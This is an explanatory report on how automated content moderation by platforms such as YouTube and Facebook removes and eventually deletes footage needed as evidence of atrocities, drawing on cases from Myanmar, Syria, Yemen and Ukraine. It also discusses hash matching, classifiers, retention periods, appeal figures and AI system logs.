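# When automated removal of harmful content destroys records needed for accountability

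## Why removed material can matter years later

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service and removing what breaks the rules. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok leave much of this to software, which can take a video down before any user has watched it. Some of the removed material, such as footage of killings or posts calling for violence, is also evidence of serious crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (September 2020) reported that companies were removing harmful material faster and more often, but had no arrangement for keeping it where investigators could reach it.

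Human Rights Watch says companies "are right to promptly remove content that could incite violence". After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, killing 51 people, governments pressed companies to act faster. Copies left online spread the attacker's message and may inspire imitators. Armed groups also recruit through social media. AFP's *Facebook, TikTok promoted Colombian armed groups' content to recruit children* (2026) reports on a Human Rights Watch investigation in Colombia that found posts glorifying life in the groups' ranks and concluded that the platforms in some cases "appeared to promote" the posts.

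The best-known failure to remove material in time comes from Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 740,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Facebook has since admitted it failed to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". It is harder to establish how far the posts caused the violence. The analyst Richard Horsey told TIME that the link was debatable, though he thought online hate speech had been key in building a nearly unchallenged consensus against the Rohingya. The danger remains. The advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts containing what it classed as actionable hate speech. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge of hate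 speech in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, while social media companies have reduced moderation.

Removal also protects viewers from coming across footage of a killing without warning, and it protects the people in the footage. In 2019 a Dutch court convicted a man of a war crime for posing beside a corpse on a crucifix in Syria and putting the photograph on Facebook; the charges included an outrage on personal dignity. Leaving such a picture online prolongs the violation of the dead person's dignity. A living person whose face is visible, such as a protester, may be in danger for as long as the footage stays up.

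Almost all of these are reasons to remove material from public view. They do not settle whether the company should also destroy its own copy, or what should happen to the record afterward.

### Removal, deletion and output suppression

Removal means taking material out of public view, though a copy may still exist on the company's servers. Deletion means permanently destroying the stored copy. People tend to use "deleted" for both, which hides the interval between them, often the only time an investigator can act. Output suppression means stopping an AI system from producing or showing something, whether by a filter, a refusal or training.

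In a hypothetical case, a soldier films a comrade shooting a prisoner at a checkpoint and uploads the clip. Software removes it within seconds. Users see an error message, but the company still holds the file, the account name, the upload time and a note of which rule the clip broke. A prosecutor with a warrant could obtain all of it. The company keeps the file for a retention period of four months, then deletes it.

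A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, may survive after the file is removed. With a cryptographic hash, any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If police later find a copy of a removed clip on somebody's phone, they can compute its hash and show that it is identical to the file the company removed. They cannot rebuild the clip from the hash, so if no other copy exists, the hash proves only that some file was once there.

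Now suppose the soldier asks an AI chatbot to write a caption celebrating the killing, and a filter blocks the answer before it reaches him. No post ever existed, so there is nothing to remove. If the company keeps a log (a stored, time-ordered record of what a system received, did and returned), an investigator could read the request and perhaps the blocked draft. Otherwise, the company has no record that anyone asked for the caption.

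### Who comes asking

National police and prosecutors have the most power to obtain removed material, because in most countries they can use a warrant, subpoena or court order to compel a company to hand it over. In 2020, Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in which videos and photos from social media had helped prosecutors in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden win convictions for crimes in Iraq and Syria. One European war crimes officer called such content "absolutely crucial", especially for preliminary investigations and for countries that police cannot enter.

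International bodies have less power. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national authorities are unable or unwilling to act, but its investigators cannot rely on subpoenas and search warrants. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The UN also sets up investigative mechanisms, such as the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), established in 2018, to collect evidence and prepare files for prosecutors elsewhere. *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, a research project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes platforms as "the de facto record-holders of atrocity documentation" and points out that most international justice bodies have no authority to make them preserve or disclose anything.

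Civil society groups and journalists have no legal power over the companies, yet they are often first on the scene. Much of their work is open source investigation, which relies on publicly available information such as social media posts. Syrian Archive, a group that citizen journalists and technologists started in Turkey in 2014, has worked with reporters, lawyers and ICC investigators, according to *Transitional Justice in the Absence of Transition*. Such groups save their own copies because they cannot count on anyone else to do so.

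An air strike near Mosul shows how important one saved copy can be. In September 2015 the US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State posted a video of the strike on YouTube, with a caption that identified the target as a car-bomb factory. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, watched it and recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. Journalists working for the New York Times Magazine preserved the video. In November 2016, after one of them asked about the strike, the coalition took the video down itself, so the removal had nothing to do with YouTube's rules. The coalition eventually offered Razzo compensation, which he refused as far too small.

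Other groups also have an interest in the records when AI systems are involved. Regulators may want to check whether a company obeyed the law. Civil litigants, such as users who claim that a system harmed them, need records to support a lawsuit. Independent evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, may need to see what a system did.

### The item, its metadata and the decision record

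The video or post itself is the most direct proof that something happened. In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over a series of killings. The warrant relied largely on seven videos from social media, some posted by his own unit. In incitement cases, the post may itself be the crime.

A video rarely proves a whole case, though. Jessica Peake argues in *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* (2024) that digital evidence can help establish both the criminal act and the intention behind it, but that investigators are unlikely to have footage of the entire chain of events. More often they use it to corroborate other evidence, find witnesses, or connect the person who carried out a crime with the commander who ordered it. From 2013, ICC prosecutors similarly used Facebook to show a relationship between people involved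 in alleged witness tampering in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba.

Connections of that sort often depend on metadata, which is data about an item, such as its uploader, time, place and device. The IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined posts from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages and identified 10,485 items containing hate speech, as The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports. Most of the pages had no outward tie to the military, and some covered celebrity news. The posts alone would have shown a lot of hatred from apparently unrelated sources. The IIMM linked the pages through the people who had created and run them, and through IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, posts on the pages regularly came from addresses that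 the Myanmar military also used, and identical material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes.

An outsider could have noticed the matching posts but not the IP addresses, which a Facebook page does not display to visitors. Anyone who archives only a platform's public posts will therefore miss some of the strongest evidence of who was behind them.

The third kind of record, the decision record, shows what the company removed, when, under which rule or by which model, and after what review. An investigator can use it to learn when the company recognised a danger and how it responded. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the campaign against the Rohingya began. It removed six because it considered that they had engaged in human rights violations, and the other 37 for misrepresenting who ran them, under a rule against "coordinated inauthentic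 behaviour". An investigator who asked only for pages Meta had removed as hate speech could therefore have missed most of the network.

### Seconds, months and years

Platforms can remove content in seconds, but it is hard to find out how long they keep the stored copy. When Human Rights Watch asked in 2020, Facebook replied that the time limit varied with the type of abuse and that law enforcement could request an extension. Its published policy was to preserve content for 90 days after receiving a valid request, while it waited for formal legal papers. Twitter said only that it kept different types of information for different lengths of time. However, Human Rights Watch knew of content that Facebook had held for much longer than 90 days, and of at least one case in which YouTube restored content two years after taking it down. A copy may therefore outlast the stated period, but investigators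 cannot count on it.

Investigations of atrocities are much slower than automated removal. Fighting keeps investigators out, suspects stay in power or disappear abroad, and the ICC usually steps in only after national authorities have failed to. In May 2012, members of a Syrian armed group executed seven captured soldiers. One of the killers, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, later sought asylum in Sweden, where the authorities began investigating him in 2016 for lying about an earlier arrest in Italy. During that investigation, they found a video of the executions, and in 2017 a Swedish court sentenced him to life in prison. The video was still available because the New York Times had published it in 2013.

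The investigative group Bellingcat used online photos and videos to link a Russian missile launcher to the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. When lawyers later asked for the material, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, found that much of it had gone offline, and the group spent considerable time looking for other copies. The al-Werfalli case went more smoothly because ICC investigators were, unusually, following the killings as they happened and could save the videos at once.

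In Myanmar, the whole sequence took more than nine years. Facebook removed the 43 pages in August 2018 but preserved the data. The Gambia brought its genocide case against Myanmar to the ICJ in November 2019, and its lawyers relied on officials' Facebook posts as evidence of intent. Had Facebook kept the removed pages for only 90 days, they would have been gone about a year before the case began. In August 2020, Facebook announced that it had provided data to the IIMM. A person with knowledge of the IIMM's work told Human Rights Watch that losing access to such content could halt some of its investigations completely.

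On 19 November 2026 the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the ICJ's first such finding against a state, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes a section to the "Facebook military network" and treats anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. The judges also weighed witness testimony and the reports of UN investigators, so the verdict did not rest on the Facebook record alone.

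How long that record lasted is also little reassurance about other removed material. By August 2018 the plight of the Rohingya was widely known around the world, and Facebook had good reason to expect that somebody would ask for the data. A company has no such warning about a single clip of a killing that no journalist has yet reported.

The same question arises when a company deletes an AI system's logs, or blocks an output without recording that it did so. The harm may come to light only months later, when a regulator or an injured user asks what the system did after the logs' retention period has ended.

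## How automated moderation removes a post and what disappears with it

Large platforms check a video in stages, several of them before anyone has watched it. Software compares the file with fingerprints of material the company already knows, then estimates how likely the video is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the company publishes the video, removes it or passes it to a human reviewer. The uploader can usually appeal against a removal. If the video stays down, the company keeps its copy for a retention period and then deletes it.

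In a hypothetical case, a media centre in a besieged town obtains a video of an armed group executing prisoners, which the group made to advertise itself. The centre's volunteers blur the prisoners' faces, add a caption with the date and the name of the village, and upload the video to YouTube as a record of a crime.

### Matching against known material

According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, automated scanning starts as soon as a user tries to publish a video. Part of the scan is hash matching. YouTube keeps hashes of videos it has already judged to break its rules and automatically removes new uploads of the same material.

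A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 matches only exact copies, so the blurred faces alone would keep it from matching the media centre's clip.

A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. A program checks whether each part of an image is brighter or darker than the average and writes a 0 or a 1 for each part, producing a string of 25 digits. Blurring a face might change one or two of them. The software counts the digits that differ between two hashes and reports a match if the count is below a chosen limit. Meta's PDQ, a perceptual hash for images, uses a more elaborate method and produces 256 binary digits.

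Perceptual hashes are designed to catch altered copies of a video, whatever the reason for the alteration. A propagandist who crops the execution video to evade the filter and a volunteer who blurs it to protect the victims' dignity may therefore both get a match. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2020 that any edit, such as shortening a clip or slowing it down, would let it bypass hash filtering, but that is true only of exact matching.

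If the platform blocks the media centre's clip at this point, the clip never gets a public page. Nobody can comment on it, save its link or testify later to having seen it. The platform's record of the decision may also be incomplete. In YouTube's early years, reviewers logged what they had done to a video but not why. When software now blocks an exact copy of one of those old videos, Google has no policy reason to give, so it counts the removal as "Other". An investigator who asked for everything YouTube had removed as violent extremism would miss that removal.

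### The shared database

A clip that is new to YouTube may still match, because companies share hashes. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a shared database of terrorist material. The industry set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. GIFCT, now an independent nonprofit, runs the database. GIFCT's *2025* (2025) puts the membership at nearly 40 companies, including seven that joined that year, among them TikTok, Snap and the AI company Anthropic. Not every member uses the database.

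According to GIFCT (2025), the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing some 330,000 visually distinct images, 78,000 videos and 200 PDF documents. It supports both exact and perceptual hashes. A member that finds terrorist material computes its hash and submits it with labels describing the content. Other members check their own platforms for matches, and each decides under its own rules what to do about them.

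A match does not remove anything by itself, but Human Rights Watch thought it likely that small companies would remove matches automatically because they could not afford to review each one. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing in 2019 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and the video advocacy group WITNESS, objected that one company's mistake could spread across the internet this way, with no outside body to correct it. Members can tell each other that they disagree with a hash, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, most of it favourable.

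About three quarters of the hashes with a behavioural label are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts. That label may accurately describe the armed group's purpose, but someone else can post the same footage for a different purpose.

The GIFCT database offers little help to an investigator trying to recover the footage. GIFCT stores no original content, and its hashes have no link to the platform or user they came from. This protects users' privacy, but no one can use a hash to trace the uploader. Only member companies have access, and a member may withdraw a hash from the database once it no longer retains the corresponding content.

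### Why a classifier confuses documentation with propaganda

If the clip matches nothing, the platform can still run it through a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort content into categories. Al Jaloud and colleagues explain that a company builds a classifier for extremist video by training it on a large number of videos that the company considers extremist, such as Islamic State productions. The classifier then gives each new video a score, which we can think of as a number between 0 and 1, and the company sets thresholds for what to do with it. The company might remove everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and publish the rest.

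The media centre's clip uses the armed group's own frames, so it shows the same flag, weapons and dead men. A classifier that works from picture and sound receives almost the same input for both versions and will give them almost the same score. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, since it would either remove both versions or leave both online. More training videos of the same kind would not help much either.

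The difference between propaganda and documentation lies mostly outside the footage, in the caption, the channel's other videos, and who runs the channel. A system that considers these may do better, but propagandists can write neutral captions too. Twitter told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that the technology of the time was not accurate enough to fully automate such decisions, and that it used content detection to decide what humans should review first. YouTube similarly sends flagged videos to reviewers in general, unless it has "a high degree of certainty" that the content breaks the rules. Reviewers are supposed to leave up material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. In March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic kept reviewers from their offices, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review.

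Human reviewers also remove posts by mistake. In 2017 Facebook removed a satirical picture that an Emirati journalist had posted of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, with a rainbow Pride flag laid over him. The moderators had instructions to remove most images showing the faces of known terrorist leaders.

Sometimes a reviewer understands a post perfectly and still has to remove it. In late 2024 two Facebook users in Syria, one of whom identified as a journalist, shared content from leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that was about to overthrow President Bashar al-Assad. Meta's rules prohibit passing on communications from organisations it designates as dangerous, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the posts' removal. In *Multiple Case Decision*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, called on the company to restore both posts because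 they were newsworthy.

Meta is replacing part of this system with large language models, which can read a caption together with the images. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that the transition would take place over the next few years, with less human review in areas that are easy to automate. By March 2026 it had begun to deploy the new systems. They may well judge context better than older classifiers, but the test Meta described involved accounts impersonating celebrities, where the right answer is much easier to establish than it is for war footage.

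### Removal, appeal and deletion

Suppose the classifier gives the media centre's clip a high score and YouTube takes it down. The comments disappear with the video, including any where a neighbour named the street or recognised one of the gunmen. Links to it in news articles and human rights reports lead to an error message.

The removal also counts against the channel. YouTube gives a warning for a first violation and a strike for each later one, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel and remove every video on it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that in one quarter, apparently the last of 2024, YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos individually and another 54.2 million by terminating their channels. Spam accounted for 87% of the terminated channels, so most of those videos were probably no loss to anyone, but YouTube terminated 46,777 channels for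 promoting violence or violent extremism. Al Jaloud and colleagues report that YouTube's automated flagging had earlier ended thousands of Syrian channels that documented human rights violations, including those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center.

An uploader has 30 days to appeal, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at the case. Google's *Appeals* records 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstated videos in the same quarter. Uploaders appealed against roughly one removal in twenty and won about 15% of those appeals, so YouTube restored fewer than 1% of the videos it removed. These rates are approximate because some of the appeals concerned removals from the previous quarter.

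A low appeal rate does not mean that the people who did not appeal accepted the decision. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that restoring content is nearly impossible if the person who posted it has died, is under arrest or has no access to email, all of which are common in a war. YouTube also bars appeals against removals on privacy grounds, and Meta bars them in cases with "extreme safety concerns".

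If an appeal fails or nobody files one, all that remains is the copy on the company's servers. Companies have said little about how long they keep it. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that the limit varied with the type of abuse, and attributed the eventual deletion to "legislative restrictions on data retention". Google had not replied to Human Rights Watch's questions by the time the organisation published. GIFCT says only that each member has its own retention period and that privacy law is why the content isn't kept longer. Investigators cannot work out from these answers when a copy will be deleted.

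If the company deletes the comments, upload details and decision record on the same schedule as the video file, nobody can later establish what the video showed, who posted it or why the company removed it. If it keeps some of these records longer, an investigator may at least learn that the video existed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

No company publishes the share of documentary war footage it removes, so the figures here are made up. The starting removal rate is set high so that the effect of each change is easy to see.

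Suppose activists upload 2,000 documentary videos. The platform removes 1,600 of them (80%), restores 160 of those (10%) on appeal, and deletes the other 1,440 on day 90. An investigator who arrives in year three finds 560 videos, the 400 that the platform never removed and the 160 that it restored.

If activists upload N videos, and the platform removes a share r of them and later restores a share a of the removed videos, then N × (1 − r × (1 − a)) videos are still public. With 2,000 uploads, 80% removed and 10% of those restored, that is 2,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 560 videos.

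The formula leaves out the retention period because it affects only the copies out of public view. The investigator can use those copies if the company still has them in year three and the investigator has the legal power to demand them. The table shows what happens when the company raises the threshold, and so removes fewer videos, or keeps the removed ones longer.

| Share removed | Restored on appeal | Found in year three: 90-day retention | Found in year three: one-year retention | Found in year three: four-year retention, with legal power to obtain copies |
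|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 560 | 560 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 80 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 40 | 1,640 | 1,640 | 2,000 |

Extending the retention period from 90 days to a year saves nothing for this investigator, but extending it to four years saves everything. Over many investigations the effect would be more gradual, since some investigators arrive after two months and others after ten years, but a short extension mainly helps those who were already quick. Raising the threshold helps at every stage, and only that change helps journalists, who cannot compel the company to hand over anything.

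For a prosecutor, though, retention matters more, as long as it lasts longer than the delay. Keeping removed videos on a restricted server also keeps them out of public view, whereas a higher removal threshold would leave more real propaganda online along with the documentation. However, storing the videos creates privacy and security risks.

Better appeals would save fewer videos than a lower removal rate. The platform would have to restore 55% of the videos it removes, instead of 10%, to save as many as it would by halving the removal rate.

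### The pressure to remove quickly

Companies cannot always wait until they are certain before removing something. Under an EU regulation on terrorist content online, adopted in 2021 and applied since June 2022, a company that receives a removal order from a national authority has one hour to remove the material or block access to it in the EU. Companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

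Human Rights Watch criticised the draft in 2020, warning that authorities might issue orders without a judge's warrant, that the one-hour deadline would encourage companies to remove too much, and that small companies might have to close because they lacked the staff to comply. It also objected to a proposed requirement to use machine learning to find terrorist material. The adopted regulation does not oblige companies to use automated tools, but it kept the deadline. It also requires companies to preserve what they remove under the regulation for six months.

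The regulation exempts material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, and requires an assessment to establish the true purpose. As written, the exemption covers the media centre's clip, but an hour is very little time for a company to find out who runs a channel in a besieged town. Much therefore depends on how carefully the authority has checked before it issues the order.

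The exemption also limits only what counts as terrorist content under the regulation. A company can still remove the same clip under its own rules without an order. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

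When an attacker streams or records a killing, GIFCT can alert its members and prompt them to share hashes of the footage. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations of its incident response system in 2025, up from seven the year before. GIFCT's published percentages imply that roughly 90,000 of the hashes in its database at the end of 2024 concerned the Christchurch attack alone. A platform that waited for a person to examine each of those items would have left many of them up for days.

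### What the published figures count

The early-2020 figures that Human Rights Watch collected are old but still useful because they distinguish restorations after an appeal from other restorations. Between January and March 2020, YouTube removed 6,111,008 videos, 93.4% of which automated systems had flagged.

| Facebook category | Removed | Flagged automatically | Appealed | Restored on appeal | Restored without appeal |
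|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 99.3% | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 99.0% | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 88.8% | 1.3 million | 63,600 | 1,100 |
| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 96.7% | 232,900 | 57,300 | 11,300 |

In the terrorism category, Facebook restored almost nine times as many items without an appeal as it did after one, so counting only successful appeals would capture about a tenth of the restorations. The original removals may not all have been mistakes, since Meta also restores content when circumstances change.

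Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. In the quarter with 9.5 million removals, automated systems were the first to flag 96.5% of the videos, and YouTube removed 55% before anyone had watched them. Outside archivists could not have saved those videos, more than five million in three months, from the site. The totals exclude comments that disappear when YouTube removes a video or terminates an account. Google also sometimes corrects its figures. Its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* shows that bugs had inflated the number of reinstated videos for one quarter of 2023 from 26,483 to 31,183.

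TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to *TikTok*, an article in the trade publication Global Dating Insights that cites the company's EU transparency report. That total includes advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, so it is not comparable with YouTube's count of videos.

Meta now publishes estimates of how often its removals are correct, which were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026 (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The rate had been stable in late 2025 except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These are averages over every kind of rule, and the rate for war footage could be far lower. They also count a removal as correct if it follows Meta's own rules, even when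 the post is evidence of a crime, such as a soldier's video of himself shooting a prisoner.

According to EU figures, users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act came into application, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole. The figures also leave out decisions that nobody was able to appeal.

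The same law created the DSA Transparency Database, the nearest thing to a public collection of decision records. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons to it for their moderation decisions in the EU. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days, in late 2023, and compared them with the companies' transparency reports. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure, which did not fully suit what they had to report. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the worst inconsistencies.

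Even a perfectly consistent database would leave out most of what an investigator needs. Platforms write the entries themselves, and the public record excludes the removed content and personal data about whoever posted it. An investigator could learn that a platform removed a video on a certain day under a rule against terrorism, and whether software made the decision, but could not watch the video or identify the uploader.

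## What has been lost: counts and cases from Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza

Nobody outside the platforms knows how much war documentation they have removed. The available figures come mostly from organisations that saved links or copies of posts and later checked whether the originals were still online. These checks can show that a post has disappeared, but usually not who took it down.

### Checking old links

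In reports published between January 2007 and February 2020, Human Rights Watch linked to at least 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that supported allegations of abuse. When its staff checked the links in April 2020, they could no longer open 619 of them, or 11%. Most of the reports were less than five years old, so many of the links were recent. The error messages rarely gave a reason. Some read only "Video unavailable", and others were prompts to try again later, which staff did many times without success.

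Mnemonic, the nonprofit that runs the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive, does the same thing on a much larger scale. It copies posts to its own servers and compares its collection with what is still online. The table shows its results for June 2020 alongside those of Human Rights Watch.

| Collection | Items saved or cited | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch citations, all three platforms | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
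| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

In both archives, YouTube videos had disappeared more often than tweets. Syrian material had disappeared more often than Yemeni material, but the Syrian war began earlier, so many of its videos had been online for longer.

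In March 2021 Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic told the news agency AFP, whose report the Kurdish outlet Rudaw carried, that almost a quarter of the Syrian collection was missing from YouTube. The share had been 21% nine months earlier, but the archive may have added videos in between, so the two figures may not cover the same collection. All of these counts are now more than five years old.

In an earlier count, Al Jaloud and colleagues reported that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations in Syria had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019. Of these, 381 documented attacks on hospitals or other medical facilities, which have special protection under the laws of war. One, from August 2012, showed government forces shelling staff and patients inside the national hospital in Tafas.

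### What the percentages leave out

When a video goes missing, the platform may have removed it, or the uploader may have deleted it or made it private. People who have fled a war, or whose town has changed hands, may have good reason to hide what they once posted. Christoph Koettl, then an analyst at Amnesty International, once received a link to a YouTube video that reportedly showed an unlawful killing in Nigeria, but the video was gone when he clicked. YouTube told him that it could not restore it. A spokesperson later explained that the company has to respect the uploader's wishes in such cases, even if a human rights group says the video may be evidence. The archives' percentages include cases like this, so they overstate how much the platforms themselves removed.

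They also leave out anything a platform removed before an archive could save it. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose people upload 1,000 videos of a war, and the platform blocks 300 of them before anyone can make a copy. An archive saves half of the remaining 700. Later, the platform removes 100 of the 700, and uploaders take down another 40. If the archive's half is typical, 70 of its 350 videos are no longer online, and it reports a loss of 20%. But the platform has blocked or removed 400 of the 1,000 videos, or 40%.

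If the platform instead blocks nothing at upload, and videos disappear afterwards at the same rates as before, the archive still reports 20%, but the platform has removed only about 14% of the videos. The same published figure can therefore result from very different amounts of removal.

The counts also cover only what was missing at the time of the check. If YouTube removed a video in 2017 and restored it in 2018, a check in 2020 would count it as online, even though an investigator looking for it before it was restored would not have found it.

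Mnemonic can only check videos it has already copied, so every video in its counts still exists. Its figures exclude permanent losses, which usually become known only if the person who made the recording talks about the loss.

The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* describes one such loss. In January 2014 a barrel bomb destroyed a bakery in al-Bab, in Syria's Aleppo province. A local media activist named Abdulsalam photographed the wreckage and the bodies, and uploaded the pictures to Facebook within hours, partly because he feared losing his camera or computer. Seven months later Facebook told him it had removed the pictures after other users complained that they were too gory. By then the Islamic State had stormed the town and burned his office, along with the hard drive that held his other copies.

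Ole Solvang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, had been investigating a pattern of helicopter attacks on bakeries in the area but never saw the photographs. He said such pictures could become important evidence if there was ever a trial. Facebook may have kept a copy for a while, but Abdulsalam had nothing left to give an investigator.

### YouTube's removals in Syria in 2017

In the summer of 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find videos that might be extremist propaganda or too violent. Channels that documented the Syrian war soon started to disappear.

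News reports disagree about how many channels YouTube closed. The Intercept reported that it shut down 900 groups and individuals "almost overnight". According to The New Arab, Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had closed about 180 channels since June. Al-Khatib's account is more precise, and it suggests that 900 was the number he reviewed, not the number YouTube shut down.

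The Syrian Archive helped restore about 20 channels, which together held some 400,000 videos. YouTube had not yet decided on another 150,000. A local media group's channel could contain most of what the group had ever filmed. Obayda Abo-Al Bara, a manager at the Idlib Media Center, described the loss of its channel as "three years of documentation, just gone, in a moment". YouTube also closed a channel run by Bellingcat, the investigative group that had traced the missile launcher in the MH17 case.

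Given the timing, the new software probably caused most of this, but human reviewers may have approved many of the mistakes. Human Rights Watch notes that YouTube's stated practice at the time was still to have people review flagged videos before removing them.

Al-Khatib told reporters in 2017 that "nothing is lost forever yet". By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos, according to the AFP report in Rudaw, although this was only a fraction of what YouTube had removed. YouTube could restore the videos because it had hidden them from the public but kept its own copies.

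However, someone had to notice that the videos were missing and know whom to ask, and few uploaders have an international news organisation to ask on their behalf. In 2020 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that runs a news service, contacted YouTube about missing videos by a user named Razzouk. According to the Taipei Times (2020), a YouTube spokesman admitted that the company had removed them in error, even though nobody had appealed, and YouTube restored 17 of them.

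When the Syrian Archive pressed YouTube in 2017 to restore some of the footage, YouTube's staff seemed unaware that the ICC had just issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli based on social media videos. The Violation Documentation Center, a Syrian human rights group, decided to stop using YouTube and build its own storage. Many smaller groups could not afford to do that, and they also relied on YouTube's free tools for editing and translating their footage.

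### A video from Yemen that vanished overnight

In June 2015 an air strike hit the Sabr Valley in northern Yemen and killed at least 55 civilians, according to Amnesty International. Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, was still looking into the strike on 28 July 2019, when he found a YouTube video much clearer than anything he had seen before. It showed the bomb falling and the children it had killed, with enough of the surrounding hills to establish where the camera had been. Waters already had photographs of the children, but none that placed them at the site of the strike.

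The video had been online for several years. Waters sent the link to a colleague, who watched it. When Waters tried to watch it again the next day, it was gone.

Waters wondered whether the two of them had set off an algorithm by watching the video. An acquaintance asked YouTube about it on his behalf. The acquaintance told Waters that he could not reveal how the mechanism worked, but that the removal was "certainly not completely random". Waters could not get a copy from the company, but in 2020 he found that the Yemeni Archive had saved one.

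In the archive's statistics, this video would be one of the 61,236 that had gone offline. Waters would have counted it as a total loss for about a year, only because he did not know the copy existed.

### Ukraine and the BBC's test

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced a vast amount of footage, but there appears to be no public count of how much has been lost that is comparable to Mnemonic's. In the BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS says none of the platforms is very transparent and TikTok is less transparent than some others.

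In 2023 BBC journalists tested how Instagram and YouTube handle war footage by uploading four videos from dummy accounts. The videos were by Ihor Zakharenko, a Ukrainian who had filmed the bodies of civilians shot dead in a suburb of Kyiv. Instagram removed three of the four within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three and removed them about ten minutes later. The journalists appealed, saying the videos contained evidence of war crimes, but YouTube rejected the appeal. The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* (2023) repeated the BBC's warning that such material might be lost for good.

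Four videos by one person cannot show how often platforms remove war footage. The dummy accounts may also have made removal more likely, since they had no history of journalism for a reviewer or classifier to consider. The BBC lost no evidence because the original files were safe, but an ordinary witness might upload from a new account and then lose the phone. An outside archive would have had less than a minute to copy those three videos from Instagram before they were removed.

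### Complaints about Palestinian content

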